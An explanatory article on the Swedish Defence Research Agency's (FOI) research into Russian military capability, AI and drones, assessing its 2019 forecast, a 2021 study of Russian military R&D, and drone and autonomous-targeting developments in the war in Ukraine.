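# Swedish Defence Research Agency studies of Russian military AI and unmanned systems

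## FOI's Russia programme and its 2019 forecast of Russian military capability

The Swedish Defence Research Agency (Totalförsvarets forskningsinstitut, FOI) is a government agency that does research for Sweden's military and civil defence. Its Russia analysts regularly publish studies of the Russian armed forces, some of which cover drones, robotics and artificial intelligence. AI is rarely the main subject of these studies, which also cover troops, budgets, arms factories and political aims, so how far to trust FOI on Russian AI depends a good deal on how it studies Russia in general.

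### The agency, its customers and its Russia programme

Sweden created FOI in 2001 by merging its defence research establishment with its aeronautical research institute. The agency has about a thousand employees. The government sets its tasks by ordinance, and the current one, *Förordning med instruktion för Totalförsvarets forskningsinstitut* (Svensk författningssamling, 2024), took effect on 1 January 2025. It requires FOI to supply research and analytical support on security and defence policy, to report on that work continuously to the Ministry of Defence, and to accept closer direction from the ministry. FOI must also have regard for integrity, relevance and scientific quality, and spread its results to society at large. The ministry can therefore choose what FOI studies, and although nothing in the instruction lets it dictate the findings, its role in ordering the work is relevant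 to how they are read.

*FOI: Espionage in Europe Becomes More Complex*, an article on the trade news site Nordic Defence Sector, described an FOI analysis of 70 European espionage cases from 2008 to 2024. The Swedish Security Service, the signals intelligence agency and the Military Intelligence and Security Service (MUST) also order studies from FOI, and they commissioned this one, which used open sources.

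Most of FOI's work on Russia comes from its Russia and Eurasia Studies Programme, or RUFS. The acronym fits an older name, "Russian Foreign, Defence and Security Policy", which Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS) used when it published joint research with Swedish researchers. The programme covers foreign and domestic politics, the economy, the arms industry and the armed forces. It is not quite clear who leads it now. The biographical note *Dr. Carolina Vendil Pallin*, last updated in November 2025, lists Vendil Pallin as its head. *Carolina Vendil Pallin*, a profile by the Estonian think tank ICDS updated in April 2026, mentions only that Vendil Pallin works in the programme. The leadership may have changed, or the ICDS profile may just be worded more loosely.

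FOI is only partly distinct from an intelligence service. Svensk författningssamling states that FOI conducts defence intelligence activity, and the older Svensk författningssamling's *Förordning om försvarsunderrättelseverksamhet* (2000) already listed FOI's predecessor among the agencies that do so. But that ordinance required only the Armed Forces and the signals intelligence agency to inform the government about intelligence collected by "special methods", which suggests that they did the secret collection and the researchers did not. MUST is part of the Armed Forces, and the main chapters of its *Annual report 2025* cover threats to Sweden. A RUFS study names its authors and lists its sources, so an outsider can check it. Staff do move between the two organisations. Lisa Gustafsson, whom the government appointed FOI's deputy director general from 15 October 2026, had earlier held leadership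 roles at MUST, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *New director general for FOI*.

### Drones, automation and AI

Military AI is software that does tasks for armed forces such as recognising targets, analysing data or supporting command decisions. For example, a program might search hours of drone footage and mark whatever looks like an armoured vehicle. An unmanned system is an aircraft, vehicle or vessel with no crew on board, whether a person or software steers it. One example is the Uran-9, a Russian tracked combat vehicle armed with a gun and missiles. Autonomous targeting means that a weapon's own software selects or pursues a target without a human steering it at that stage, as when an attack drone keeps following a truck after jamming has cut the radio link to its pilot. Nordic Defence Sector reported in *FOI: Drones Change the Conditions in Ground Combat* that FOI expected both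 sides in Ukraine to use such drones more widely from the autumn of 2025, with human operators officially still deciding on strikes.

Remote control, automation and machine learning are easily confused because one drone may combine them. Under remote control, a person steers the machine over a link. In automation, software follows rules a programmer wrote beforehand, such as "hold this altitude" or "fly home if the signal drops". In machine learning, the programmer instead supplies examples, perhaps thousands of labelled pictures of vehicles, and a training procedure adjusts the software's internal numbers until it sorts the pictures correctly. Because nobody wrote the rule it then applies to new pictures, the software can fail in ways that are hard to foresee, for example when shown a snow-covered tank, a decoy or a tractor. A pilot may fly a drone by hand while an autopilot steadies it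 and a trained model looks for targets. Counting a country's drones therefore reveals very little about its AI.

Russian military writing distinguishes *avtomatizatsiia* ("automation") from *intellektualizatsiia* ("intellectualization"). Automation means handing fixed procedures to machines, such as passing target coordinates from a headquarters to an artillery battery. Intellectualization means having weapons and command systems take over some of the judgement, such as interpreting what a sensor picks up or proposing which target to strike first. The second term is close to what English-speaking writers mean by military AI, but looser. An official can announce an "intellectualized" weapon without revealing whether it contains a trained model or a long list of rules. The English term is also imprecise. Nadibaidze (2022), in *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy*, called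 AI an "umbrella term" and treated Russian plans and capabilities as separate matters to compare.

### Working from open sources

*Russian Military Capability in a Ten-Year Perspective*, the 2011 edition of RUFS's main series, gives the best view of how the programme works. Vendil Pallin (2012) edited it for the Ministry of Defence. The report uses open sources: speeches by President Putin and the chief of the General Staff, Russian budget figures, and international data on the arms trade. The whole project team also visited Moscow in May 2011, on a trip the Swedish defence attaché helped to arrange, and talked to Vitaly Shlykov, a well-known Russian commentator on defence. Outside specialists, including Julian Cooper on the defence economy and Tor Bukkvoll on the armed forces, read draft chapters.

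Secrecy leaves gaps in such evidence, which FOI's analysts had to fill by inference. For example, Vendil Pallin wanted to know whether Russia's forces had become weaker during the drastic military reform that began in 2008. No official source acknowledged a decline. Vendil Pallin argued that organisations generally get worse at their tasks during drastic reform, that the Russian forces were probably no exception, and that a ministry under heavy criticism had every reason to keep quiet. Vendil Pallin therefore concluded that conventional capability had "probably declined somewhat". The inference is sensible but weak, since it rests on how organisations usually behave and not on any observation of Russian units.

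Exercises provide firmer evidence because large troop movements are hard to hide. According to an FOI report relayed by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, official Russian figures for the yearly strategic exercise rose from about 10,000 soldiers in 2017 to 300,000 in 2018. The two exercises took place in different parts of the country, and FOI did not rely on the figures. It examined what the troops had rehearsed over ten years and concluded that their training had shifted from managing small conflicts to starting and conducting a large-scale war.

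Propaganda distorts the evidence researchers use and sometimes the reporting of their findings. In early 2019 FOI published *Bursting the Bubble*, a study of the long-range missiles that were supposed to let Russia close off whole regions to an enemy. It concluded that these missiles were less effective than the Russian military claimed. The Russian state outlet Sputnik News covered the study in *Swedish Defence Institute Disparages S-400, Calls Russia 'Underdog'* (2019), which presented a finding about missile ranges as evidence that the "Russian threat" as a whole was exaggerated.

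Russia has announced weapons that it has not fielded, a persistent problem for anyone writing about Russian AI and robotics. Around the time of FOI's 2019 forecast, Putin named robotic systems and AI as priorities for the armed forces. The American Foreign Policy Council's *The Rise of Russia's Hi-Tech Military* contrasts this with the record in Syria: Russia flew many surveillance drones there but hit most targets with crewed aircraft and artillery, and its industry lacked the expertise and components to build long-range strike drones. Bendett et al. (2021), in *Advanced Military Technology in Russia*, similarly judged that Russia had successfully brought unmanned vehicles into its operations but was a long way from getting aerial and ground vehicles to work together as teams.

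The useful test, then, is whether a system has reached ordinary units and whether anyone has seen it in use. This test is harder to apply to software than to tanks. A satellite can photograph a new vehicle in a depot, but a photograph of a drone does not show whether it has target recognition or whether that recognition works.

### The 2019 forecast

*Russian Military Capability in a Ten-Year Perspective* is a series that began in 1999, before FOI existed in its present form. Each edition estimates what Russia's armed forces will be able to do a decade later. Vendil Pallin explained that the 2011 edition distinguished between what the forces could do at the time, what the leadership planned, and which economic, demographic, political and other conditions would help or hinder those plans. On that basis, the authors expected that overall capability could increase significantly as early as 2020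 if the reforms succeeded.

In 2013, FOI estimated Russia's fighting power on the assumption that a threat had arisen suddenly and Russian forces had to react almost at once. For the eighth edition, in 2016, it instead assumed that Russia would start the fighting, according to a passage from FOI's summary copied by the forum user Big Boss (2017) in *Russian Military Capability in a Ten-Year Perspective 2016*. The change matters a great deal for the estimate because an attacker chooses the date and can have more units ready for it.

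The ninth edition (Westerlund, Oxenstierna and colleagues, 2019) came out in December 2019 as report FOI-R--4758--SE. Its ten authors included Johan Engvall, who later wrote FOI's 2021 study of Russian military research. The Ministry of Defence commissioned the report, which used unclassified sources, and recognised experts reviewed every chapter. The fullest outside account is a review by Una Hakvåg (2020) of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, published under the report's own title. Two chapters set out which units existed and what they could do, including which were available for a given task in a given theatre. Three more covered the political, economic and industrial conditions for further growth. The report started from recent trends and warned that change could come quickly.

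Hakvåg thought highly of the report and had one complaint about its substance, which was that it did not always explain why it counted a unit as unavailable. The unit's equipment might be in routine maintenance for a few weeks, or the unit might lack competent crews, which takes longer to fix. The difference matters in a forecast of fighting power, as the invasion of Ukraine later showed, when Russia sent in units that were badly short of infantry.

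In *Russian Military Capability in a Ten-Year Perspective*, Westerlund and Oxenstierna (2019) wrote that Russia had made "substantial progress in transforming its military into an efficient fighting force", but that it probably could not sustain the pace of the past decade. They expected Russia to consolidate its gains up to 2029, notably the ability to launch a regional war, with nuclear deterrence still the first priority. A further significant rise in capability would require sustained support from the political leadership. FOI's press release, *Expect Russia to continue throwing its military weight around* (2019), described this support as more defence spending, more procurement, and renewed effort on organisation and exercises. In the same release, Gudrun Persson, who managed the project, expected Moscow to use armed force repeatedly and warned that clear signs of an imminent conflict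 would be hard to get.

The abstract, the press release and Hakvåg's review do not mention AI, robotics or unmanned systems. The abstract gives regular warfare as the report's main focus. The chapters on equipment may well cover drones, but they were not among the findings FOI highlighted. It would be wrong to credit the report with a forecast about military AI or to blame it for an incorrect one.

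Autonomous weapons appear soon afterwards in FOI's work on forecasting method. In a short 2021 article, *Describing potential adversaries towards 2045*, Gustafsson proposed extrapolating social, economic and technological trends, then deliberately looking for "trendbreakers", events or processes that dramatically change the situation. Gustafsson applied this method to Russia and arrived at two main scenarios. In "more of the same", Russia keeps upgrading Soviet-era equipment and thinks about tank warfare much as it did in the Second World War. In the other, new thinking about technologies such as autonomous weapons makes its forces dramatically more effective. Gustafsson saw signs of the first scenario but did not assign a probability to either.

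### The forecast after February 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, a little over two years after the report appeared. The report was right about Russian intentions, forecasting a long confrontation and further use of force, and it had said that Russia would be able to launch a regional war. It was less accurate about warning signs. The build-up on Ukraine's borders was plain in commercial satellite pictures, and the United States spoke publicly of an invasion for weeks beforehand, although several European governments did not believe it.

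The judgement that Russia had built an efficient fighting force proved the least accurate. Within six weeks of invading Ukraine, Russian troops had withdrawn from around Kyiv, and in September 2022 Putin ordered the mobilisation of 300,000 reservists. Russia had been able to launch a regional war but not to win it quickly. Hakvåg had pointed out that the report dealt with what forces might be available and did not try to predict how Russia would act in a conflict. But readers who took "efficient" at face value would have expected Russia to perform better.

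Russia then lost much of the army that FOI had assessed in 2019 and built another, so "consolidation" does not describe what followed well either. The new army is hard to rank as simply more or less capable. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Russian Military* (2025) describes a force that has adapted to positional warfare, fighting along nearly static lines, and is now "likely incapable of effective maneuver warfare at scale". Connolly (2026), in *Red Star Rising*, expects numerically large forces by 2030, able to threaten NATO's eastern flank, but without broad qualitative breakthroughs. The outcome depends on whether production exceeds losses, how long the stocks of old equipment last and whether foreign supplies continue. FOI had also considered industry and the economy in 2019, but as conditions for a peacetime build-up, and a war of attrition uses up equipment at a rate that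 no peacetime trend would have suggested.

The forecast period has three years left to run, and FOI does not appear to have published a tenth edition, a long gap for a series with editions in 2011, 2013, 2016 and 2019. Without a new edition to revisit the 2019 predictions, reassessment has come in separate studies. After the first year of the war, FOI published a report that covered, among many other topics, the Russian forces' capacities, mobilisation and losses. Drones became a central topic in the studies of 2025 and 2026, which examined ground combat in Ukraine and what Nordic Defence Sector's *FOI and NATO publish analyses on Russian warfare* calls the "transparent battlefield", where drones and satellites leave troops hardly anywhere to gather unseen.

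## The 2021 study of Russia's military research and AI ambitions

*Russia's Military R&D Infrastructure – A Primer* (FOI-R--5124--SE) examines how Russia organises the military research that leads to new weapons. Johan Engvall, then a deputy research director in FOI's Defence Analysis Division, wrote it for the Swedish Ministry of Defence in 2021. He had also co-written FOI's 2019 forecast.

Europe Diplomatic Magazine summarised the study and interviewed Engvall about it. Asked about the pros and cons of the Russian model, he said he had not made a major assessment of them. A primer mainly describes who does what, but his comments on rigidity, electronics and testing in war are judgements about how well the system works. They are informed opinions that later evidence can test.

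### From research institute to factory

Engvall described a chain that runs from research through development to production. Research institutes mostly do applied research for military purposes. Design bureaus then develop prototypes. Scientific production organisations combine research and development with their own factories.

If the army wanted an armed ground robot, a research institute might study how far a radio link carries between buildings and how easily an enemy could jam it. A design bureau would choose the engine, gun and cameras, then build and test a few vehicles. If the army liked the result, a factory would have to make it in quantity. Designs often stall at this stage because a prototype that engineers assembled by hand may need parts the factory cannot produce. Scientific production organisations exist to reduce this problem by letting designers find out early what the factory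 can make.

Russia does not seem to have closed the gap between research and working systems. Boulègue (2025), in *Russia's struggle to modernize its military industry*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, found that Russian research organisations have little difficulty producing ideas and blueprints but great difficulty turning them into systems.

Engvall counted about 600 research and development organisations. Since the 2000s, Russia's leadership has tried to integrate them vertically, and quite a few now belong to large state-controlled holding companies. Other counts are higher because they include more types of organisation. *High Hopes Amid Hard Realities* (2023), a study of Russian defence AI by Zysk, a professor at the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies, puts the Defence Ministry's innovation network at more than 1,200 entities, including universities, industrial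 parks and financial institutions.

Research spending is harder to trace because it is part of a defence budget that Russia increasingly keeps secret. Engvall could deduce only that at least 10 per cent of that budget goes to applied research for defence. This figure covers all fields, so outsiders cannot work out AI's share from it. Even an open budget might not show AI spending separately because, as Zysk explains, AI is less a product than a component of almost all Russia's new weapons programmes.

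The primer divides military research into seven main areas, which largely match Russia's own categories and have changed little since Soviet times. Robotics and AI are later additions, and Engvall said Russia organises them more "horizontally", across the older areas. This makes sense because a program that recognises vehicles in camera images could be useful in an aircraft, a missile or a ground robot. The arrangement also means AI researchers have to work with organisations that developed separately.

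### Era and the Advanced Research Foundation

The Era technopolis, which opened in 2018 at Anapa on the Black Sea coast, is meant to get around those divisions. It brings together military researchers, universities and arms companies to move ideas from the laboratory to the armed forces faster. Zysk describes separate parts for research, education and production. The production part includes a small factory, the Kulibin centre, which can print parts in plastic, metal and ceramics and build small numbers of prototypes. Era added an AI laboratory in September 2019. Andrei Morozov, one of Era's deputy heads, has said that almost all of its research involves AI, more as a tool than as a goal in itself.

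Conscripts do some of this work in "scientific companies", which the Defence Ministry has run since 2013. The ministry hopes that some of the conscripts will stay at Era as officers or civilian specialists. It planned to move 20 of these companies to Era by 2020 and had moved eight by 2022.

The Advanced Research Foundation, founded in 2012, takes on riskier projects, including the Marker ground robot and the Udar unmanned tank. Its budget was 3.8 billion roubles (about €90 million) in 2013, and most of the increases planned after that did not happen. DARPA, its American counterpart, had roughly forty times as much in 2022. Boulègue's Chatham House paper gives a lower starting budget of about $70 million for 40 to 50 projects, or less than $2 million each, which is enough to develop a good deal of software but covers little of the cost of developing a tank.

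### The national AI strategy and the armed forces

President Putin signed Russia's national AI strategy, with goals up to 2030, in October 2019. The state-owned bank Sberbank played a large part in drafting it, and the drafters conceded that Russia trailed the United States and China. Most of the strategy concerns investment, research, computing infrastructure, education and law. Zysk lists one directly military goal, recruiting talent to the military and security services. The strategy also called for ethical norms for AI, but the code that followed two years later covers only civilian uses.

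The armed forces' own plans are in other documents, many of them secret. *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025) describes how Russia first framed AI as a scientific and economic matter but quickly came to treat it as a military one. In 2020 Putin called AI a military priority for countering American and NATO advantages. In 2021 AI became one of the priorities of the state armament programme for 2027–2033, and in 2022 the Defence Ministry adopted a concept for using it in the armed forces.

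Russia made all of these decisions before it revised the national strategy in 2024, so its turn to military AI predates the revision. The strategy matters to the armed forces more indirectly, because training models requires programmers, data and powerful computers, and civilian universities and companies have many of these.

The government has not funded this civilian base as planned. According to Zysk, the 2019 AI roadmap put the need at 56.8 billion roubles (about €800 million) over four years, or about 14 billion a year. The December 2022 version allotted 24.6 billion over seven years, or about 3.5 billion a year. The planners also lowered their forecast for the domestic AI market from 160 billion roubles to 14 billion. Zysk could not tell whether military AI funding was cut similarly. It may well not have been, since the 2023 budget raised military and security spending at the expense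 of welfare and education.

### Engvall's argument

Engvall reasons that because Russia has fewer resources than the United States or China, its government has to set priorities. He told Europe Diplomatic Magazine that it had chosen to focus above all on AI and hypersonic systems, missiles that fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre in flight. Russia had also made substantial progress on drones after lagging behind, and had several projects on autonomous underwater vehicles and unmanned tanks.

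Concentrating scarce money works only if the projects are well chosen, and the state chooses nearly all of them. Engvall sensed a belief within the Russian system "that unless the state sets clear directives, nothing will be produced", and thought that it created a fairly rigid structure. Private firms and markets count for much less than in the West, even in civilian research. Zysk sees harm in this, because officials who control the funding are likely to pick projects on political grounds, and researchers have less reason to compete or take risks. But she also points out that support from the top has helped new technology get adopted despite the military's conservatism.

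Russian leaders had hoped that military research would advance civilian technology. They wanted 30 per cent of the defence companies' products to have civilian uses by the middle of the 2020s and 50 per cent by 2030, partly because they expected arms orders to level off or fall. The war removed that reason, and by 2025, Boulègue reported, defence spending was on course to exceed 6 per cent of GDP. Engvall had in any case thought extensive transfer from military to civilian use unrealistic because of the secrecy around military research. He seems to have been right, since Chatham House found in 2025 that the arms industry rarely dealt with the civilian sector because it classified too much and the two sides did not trust each other.

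Engvall called electronics a potential bottleneck. Russia wanted its own defence industry to cover everything from basic research to production, because relations with the West were deteriorating and sanctions made some technology hard to import. But Russia lagged in electronics, and all the technologies it favoured need chips.

Engvall thought Russia might compensate for its lack of resources by testing equipment in real wars. It had already tried out several robotic systems and some military AI applications in Syria and Ukraine to develop them further.

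Engvall was by then working with two colleagues on a new study of Russian technology development, and he presented his point about priorities as an early finding of that study. It is unclear who the colleagues were, whether FOI published the study, or under what title. Gustafsson's scenarios for 2045 cover similar topics, but there is no evidence that they came from the same project.

### Testing in Syria and Ukraine

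Using equipment in war exposes faults that range tests miss. But this can make up for a small budget only if the war resembles the next one and industry can fix the faults and produce the improved version in large numbers. According to official Russian figures cited by Zysk, the armed forces tested more than 600 weapons and other pieces of equipment in Syria, 200 of them "next generation", but these figures don't cover what happened afterwards.

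Russia tested the Uran-9 combat vehicle in Syria, where it performed badly. A Russian military researcher told a conference in St Petersburg in 2018 that its operators had repeatedly lost radio contact with it. In built-up areas they could control it from only a few hundred metres away, instead of the intended several kilometres, and its gun and sights were unreliable. These were the faults of a remote-controlled machine and had little to do with AI. The test was useful because it exposed them. Yet as late as 2023, Zysk reported only that Russia planned to bring the Uran-9 into its ground forces for "experimental military service".

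The 2022 invasion of Ukraine tested many more systems at once. On 2 February, three weeks before the invasion, CNA (2022), an American defence research organisation, predicted that Russian forces would go to war with "a burgeoning set of autonomous capabilities", useful for reconnaissance, fire and command. In September, another CNA report described piecemeal use of mine-clearing robots, no combat robots on the ground and a lack of autonomous vessels at sea. Russia nevertheless showed a range of such machines at its arms fair that year.

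Palavenis (2022), in *The Use of Emerging Disruptive Technologies by the Russian Armed Forces*, reviewed the equipment Russia had used in the first months of the war and similarly concluded that only a small part of what Russia had presented in public was in use. Palavenis found no sign of the Udar, the Marker or the T-14 Armata, a tank designed with autonomous operation in mind. Even systems that Russia had used widely in Syria were less prominent in Ukraine. The national defence management centre in Moscow was supposed to gather data from the lowest units upwards and analyse it for commanders, but it apparently did not receive data from those units.

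Immaturity is only one explanation for the missing drones. According to Palavenis, Russian commanders had also expected the operation to last three days and planned little drone support for it, and Ukrainian air defences and jamming then discouraged them from sending more. Syria had prepared them poorly for this, since the rebels there had much weaker air defences. Bad planning is a weaker explanation for the absence of ground robots, which Palavenis thought were unfinished. CNA's findings in September fit that view.

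At least one case supports Engvall. Russia tested the KUB-BLA, a small attack drone that crashes into its target, in Syria and then used it near Kyiv in 2022. Palavenis writes that it can identify and destroy a target autonomously, though that is hard to confirm from wreckage. Some of the other "AI" on the list is modest. The POM-3 landmine, for instance, compares ground vibrations with a stored catalogue of footsteps and explodes if they match, which sounds more like automation than machine learning.

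By the end of 2022, battlefield testing had not compensated for much. Engvall had said only that it might, through a process that takes years.

### Chips, sanctions and stalled innovation

Engvall's point about electronics has held up better. To recognise a target after losing its radio link, a drone needs an onboard processor that can run the software and is small, light and energy-efficient. Few countries can make such chips. In August 2022 the British think tank RUSI reported finding at least 450 foreign-made components in 27 of Russia's most modern weapons, including cruise missiles, according to Shephard Media's *Russian weapons riddled with Western electronic components, RUSI finds*. Many came from American companies, although Russia had been trying to replace imports during eight years of sanctions.

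Russia's Ministry of Digital Development argued in January 2023 that sanctions had not hampered Russian work on AI, since most algorithms are open source and anyone can download and modify them. The ministry had a point about software, and the spread of freely downloadable models has since strengthened it. But AI also requires chips, and Zysk notes that Nvidia, the American maker of the processors used in many AI products, had suspended sales to Russia. China supplied some components, although American export controls limited what China could get.

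Boulègue's 2025 Chatham House paper describes "innovation stagnation". Russian industry mostly adds new parts to proven older systems, uses lower-quality components when it cannot get the originals, and lacks young engineers because so many have left. The paper's findings match Engvall's on central control, secrecy and electronics, but its outlook is more pessimistic. A chapter in Bendett et al., which Chatham House published in the same year as Engvall's primer, had already described incremental change, with new technology going into existing weapons, a habit that sanctions have since made harder to break.

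Boulègue's claims about autonomy are too strong. He writes that the systems Russia has deployed are remote-controlled and not designed to be autonomous, and that a leap to autonomy is unlikely under current conditions. That fits the Uran-9 but not the newest attack drones, such as the V2U, which can look for targets with their own software. He does note that drones are one of the few fields where Russia has lively small technology companies. If Russia can get the chips, autonomous targeting on a cheap drone may be a much smaller leap than he supposes.

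In 2026 intelligence officials from Sweden, Finland and Estonia told the Associated Press that Russian agencies were increasingly using front companies, middlemen, hacking and spies to obtain restricted technology, according to UNB's *European officials say Russia increasing attempts to obtain Western technology*. The agencies' priorities included advanced computer technology and software updates for industrial machinery, UNB reported. Swedish authorities had recently arrested two people on suspicion of sending machine tools to Russia through a company in Turkey. A Swedish Security Service leaflet, *Rysk teknikanskaffning* ("Russian technology procurement"), warns Swedish firms that Swedish goods and technology are subject to Russian military end use. Security services have their own reasons to stress such threats, but Russia would be unlikely to go to this trouble for parts and machines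 it could make itself.

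## What FOI learned from drones and Russian military debate during the war in Ukraine

A 2025 FOI report on unmanned systems in ground combat covers how both armies in Ukraine used drones, and a 2026 report on Russian military thinking covers what Russian officers and theorists concluded from the war. Nordic Defence Sector ran a short article on each, but neither article gives the report's title, number, authors or department, so it is unclear whether the studies came from RUFS and what sources the analysts used. The articles support only general statements about FOI's findings and may well leave out reservations that FOI made.

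### Why simple drones worked

FOI found that technically limited systems, such as small attack drones, were highly effective provided that troops adapted their methods to what the machines could do. A typical attack drone at the front is a small quadcopter with a camera, a radio link and an explosive charge. It is called a first-person view (FPV) drone because the pilot wears goggles that show the camera's picture while flying it into the target. It carries little explosive, cannot fly in bad weather and can lose its link to jamming. A unit might therefore send three cheap drones at a tank, expecting to lose one to jamming and to need the other two.

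Much of the benefit of drones is speed. A soldier who spotted a vehicle used to report it to a headquarters, which had to find a free artillery battery in range, and by then the vehicle might have left. A unit with its own drones can find the vehicle, attack it and check the damage itself. OSW (2025), a Warsaw think tank that studies eastern Europe, writes that the command chain has shortened drastically, which allowed both armies to pull tanks and artillery back several kilometres from the front. OSW credits drones with nearly 85 per cent of the targets that Ukraine destroys on the front line and 70–80 per cent of Russian casualties. These shares are probably rough, since a drone often finishes off a vehicle that a mine has already stopped.

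Drones also endanger people carrying ammunition to the front or wounded soldiers back, because they have to cross ground that the enemy is watching. FOI classed logistics and medical care as high-risk tasks for this reason. Ukraine therefore wants remotely controlled vehicles to take over the most dangerous jobs. FOI judged in 2025 that ground robots had so far played a limited role, but that their use was increasing and Ukraine planned to acquire 15,000 that year.

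Ukraine's use of ground robots grew quickly. Daniel Löwenhamn, a Swedish non-commissioned officer, writes in *Om maskiner och manöver* (Militär Debatt, 2026) that Ukrainian ground robots carried out just over 171,000 supply and evacuation missions in the first ten months of 2026, or about 560 a day. FOI's description was out of date within about a year, though it was right about the direction of change. The figure covers only supply and evacuation, so it does not show that robots do much of the fighting.

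### Weeks from design to front, and Russian production

According to FOI, getting a drone from design to operational use takes weeks. This is plausible for small drones because they consist largely of commercial parts. If the enemy jams one frequency band, a workshop can fit a different radio, test it with a nearby unit and send out a batch without designing a new aircraft.

The Russian peacetime system of institutes, design bureaus and factories that Engvall described was much slower. *Beyond Lessons Learned*, a paper from the Egmont Institute, a Brussels think tank, attributes the increase in speed to a "hybrid learning system", which it considers Russia's most important military innovation since 2022. In this system, the Defence Ministry's research establishment works alongside volunteer networks, which can pass a complaint from the trenches to an engineer without waiting for a formal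 requirement.

Nordic Defence Sector's article gives only one figure for Russian output, a plan to make more than 70,000 glide bombs in 2025, or about 190 a day. The article loosely classes these as remotely controlled systems. A glide bomb is usually an ordinary bomb with wings and a guidance kit. A crewed aircraft drops it from far behind the front, and it steers itself to coordinates entered beforehand. The figure is evidence of industrial capacity, but it is of very little use for assessing drones or AI.

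Their limited explosive power helps explain why small drones have not replaced heavier weapons. They "simply do not have the explosive yield of a 250kg or 500kg bomb", according to a comment in RUSI's *How glide bombs will shape the future of the war in Ukraine* (2026). An FPV drone can kill a gun crew in the open, but it will not bring down a concrete building sheltering soldiers.

### The forecast about autonomous targeting

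FOI expected both sides to use autonomous targeting more widely in the autumn and winter of 2025. Whether it was right depends on which kind it meant. In the simpler kind, a pilot picks a target on the screen and the software flies the drone for the last few hundred metres, where jamming is strong and the drone is too low for a clear signal. In the more demanding kind, the software also picks the target.

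The simpler kind did become common. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarizes a New York Times investigation, states that armies had used machine vision at scale only to lock onto targets an operator had already chosen. AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a study with the Ukrainian research group Molfar, reports that Russia uses drones and missiles that keep homing in after they lose contact with the operator. FOI was therefore broadly right about this kind, although neither source has the monthly counts needed to check the timing.

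Russia apparently had drones that could select their own targets before FOI's forecast period began. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence directorate said that the V2U, a small Russian attack drone with an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer on board, could search for and select targets by itself. The directorate belongs to one of the warring parties, and the wreckage it examined cannot show how often the software chose a target in practice.

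Definitions also explain an apparent disagreement with the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank. The earlier CSIS study *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield". It used an American military definition that requires a system to achieve goals with little or no supervision in complex and unpredictable surroundings. A drone that follows a truck for the last ten seconds of its flight does not meet that definition.

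### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented case of a drone that may have chosen its own target is a Russian attack on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. A Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, exploded near a petrol station and killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii.

Some of the physical evidence does not depend on Ukrainian officials' claims. The officials showed reporters the wreckage of two Molniya drones, and the reporters photographed a small Nvidia computer in each. Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that these were Jetson Orin modules, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). But Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the newspaper's article.

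Ukrainian investigators reported that the drones had cameras but no antennas, and that the one that killed three people flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. They found that the module's data was unencrypted and included images of the terrain and code listing the kinds of objects the drone should recognise and attack.

They inferred from this that an operator had sent the drone to the petrol station and left the final choice of target to software trained to recognise propane tanks. The drone missed because it failed to get around a building near the station and exploded there.

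The code is the crucial evidence because only its list of target categories suggests that the drone was choosing between objects. A missing antenna rules out radio control, but a drone flying itself to a fixed point would not need an antenna either, and it could find its way with a camera and a computer. As AIN points out, American Tomahawk cruise missiles already compared the ground below with stored pictures in the 1980s. Outsiders cannot check the list of categories because the public has only the investigators' description of it, though the investigators may well be right, especially since Ukraine had found similar wreckage before July.

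Observers also disagree about what to call the attack. Digi.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* reports that Serhii Minaiev, who heads air defence in Zaporizhzhia, warned of a future like the film "Terminator". Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the strike the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with an autonomous system, and said the Nvidia chips were the best evidence that Russia is experimenting with AI. Nadibaidze, who studies Russian military AI at the University of Southern Denmark, argues in Meduza's *Forget ‘The Terminator’* (2026) that the "killer robot" label misses what matters about the strike. Even in the Ukrainian account, a person chose the petrol station and the software chose only what to hit there.

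If the investigators are right, Russia has loosened, at least in tests, the official rule that human operators decide on strikes, which FOI had noted. Ukraine may be doing the same. Its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said that its forces are testing systems in occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Ukraine dates the Russian tests in Zaporizhzhia to May 2026, after FOI's forecast period, and both sides' systems were still experimental that summer. If FOI meant drones that select their own targets, it expected them too early.

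The module costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia does not sell it in Russia, but Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, notes that resellers offer it. Ukrainian intelligence also found one, made in March 2025, in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom. At least for this purpose, Russia has got around the electronics bottleneck that Engvall identified.

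### From transparency to positional warfare

The 2026 report examines how Russian military thinkers interpreted these developments. Nordic Defence Sector covered it alongside a report by Oscar Jonsson for the NATO Defense College. FOI described a "positional stalemate" in which ground forces had been unable to conduct manoeuvre warfare, and both reports named the transparent battlefield as the main cause.

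An army that wants to break through normally tries to secretly gather more troops and vehicles in one place than the defender has there. Once through, it drives deep behind the front to reach headquarters, supplies and reserves before the defender can form a new line. Drones and satellites reveal the gathering, so the defender can shell it or send reinforcements to the same spot. The attacker therefore keeps its tanks back and sends soldiers forward a few at a time. They can take a trench or a row of trees, but too few arrive to go further and drones attack their supply lorries, so the defender has time to close the gap. When both armies face this problem, the front hardly moves and each tries to wear the other down.

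Jonsson (2026) found in *A new face of war* that Russian strategists have come to value positional warfare and attrition again. Before the war, they favoured "active defence", which was meant to move the army from static positions towards manoeuvre. They now consider the "shield" stronger than the "sword". FOI and Jonsson agree closely, but both studied Russian military thought, so their agreement is better evidence of what Russians think than of whether the Russians are right.

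FOI's 2025 report found that weather, light and electronic warfare affect how transparent the battlefield is. Fog hides a column from many drones, and strong jamming can keep drones away from a stretch of road. An army that could prevent its enemy from seeing it for long enough might still be able to concentrate its forces.

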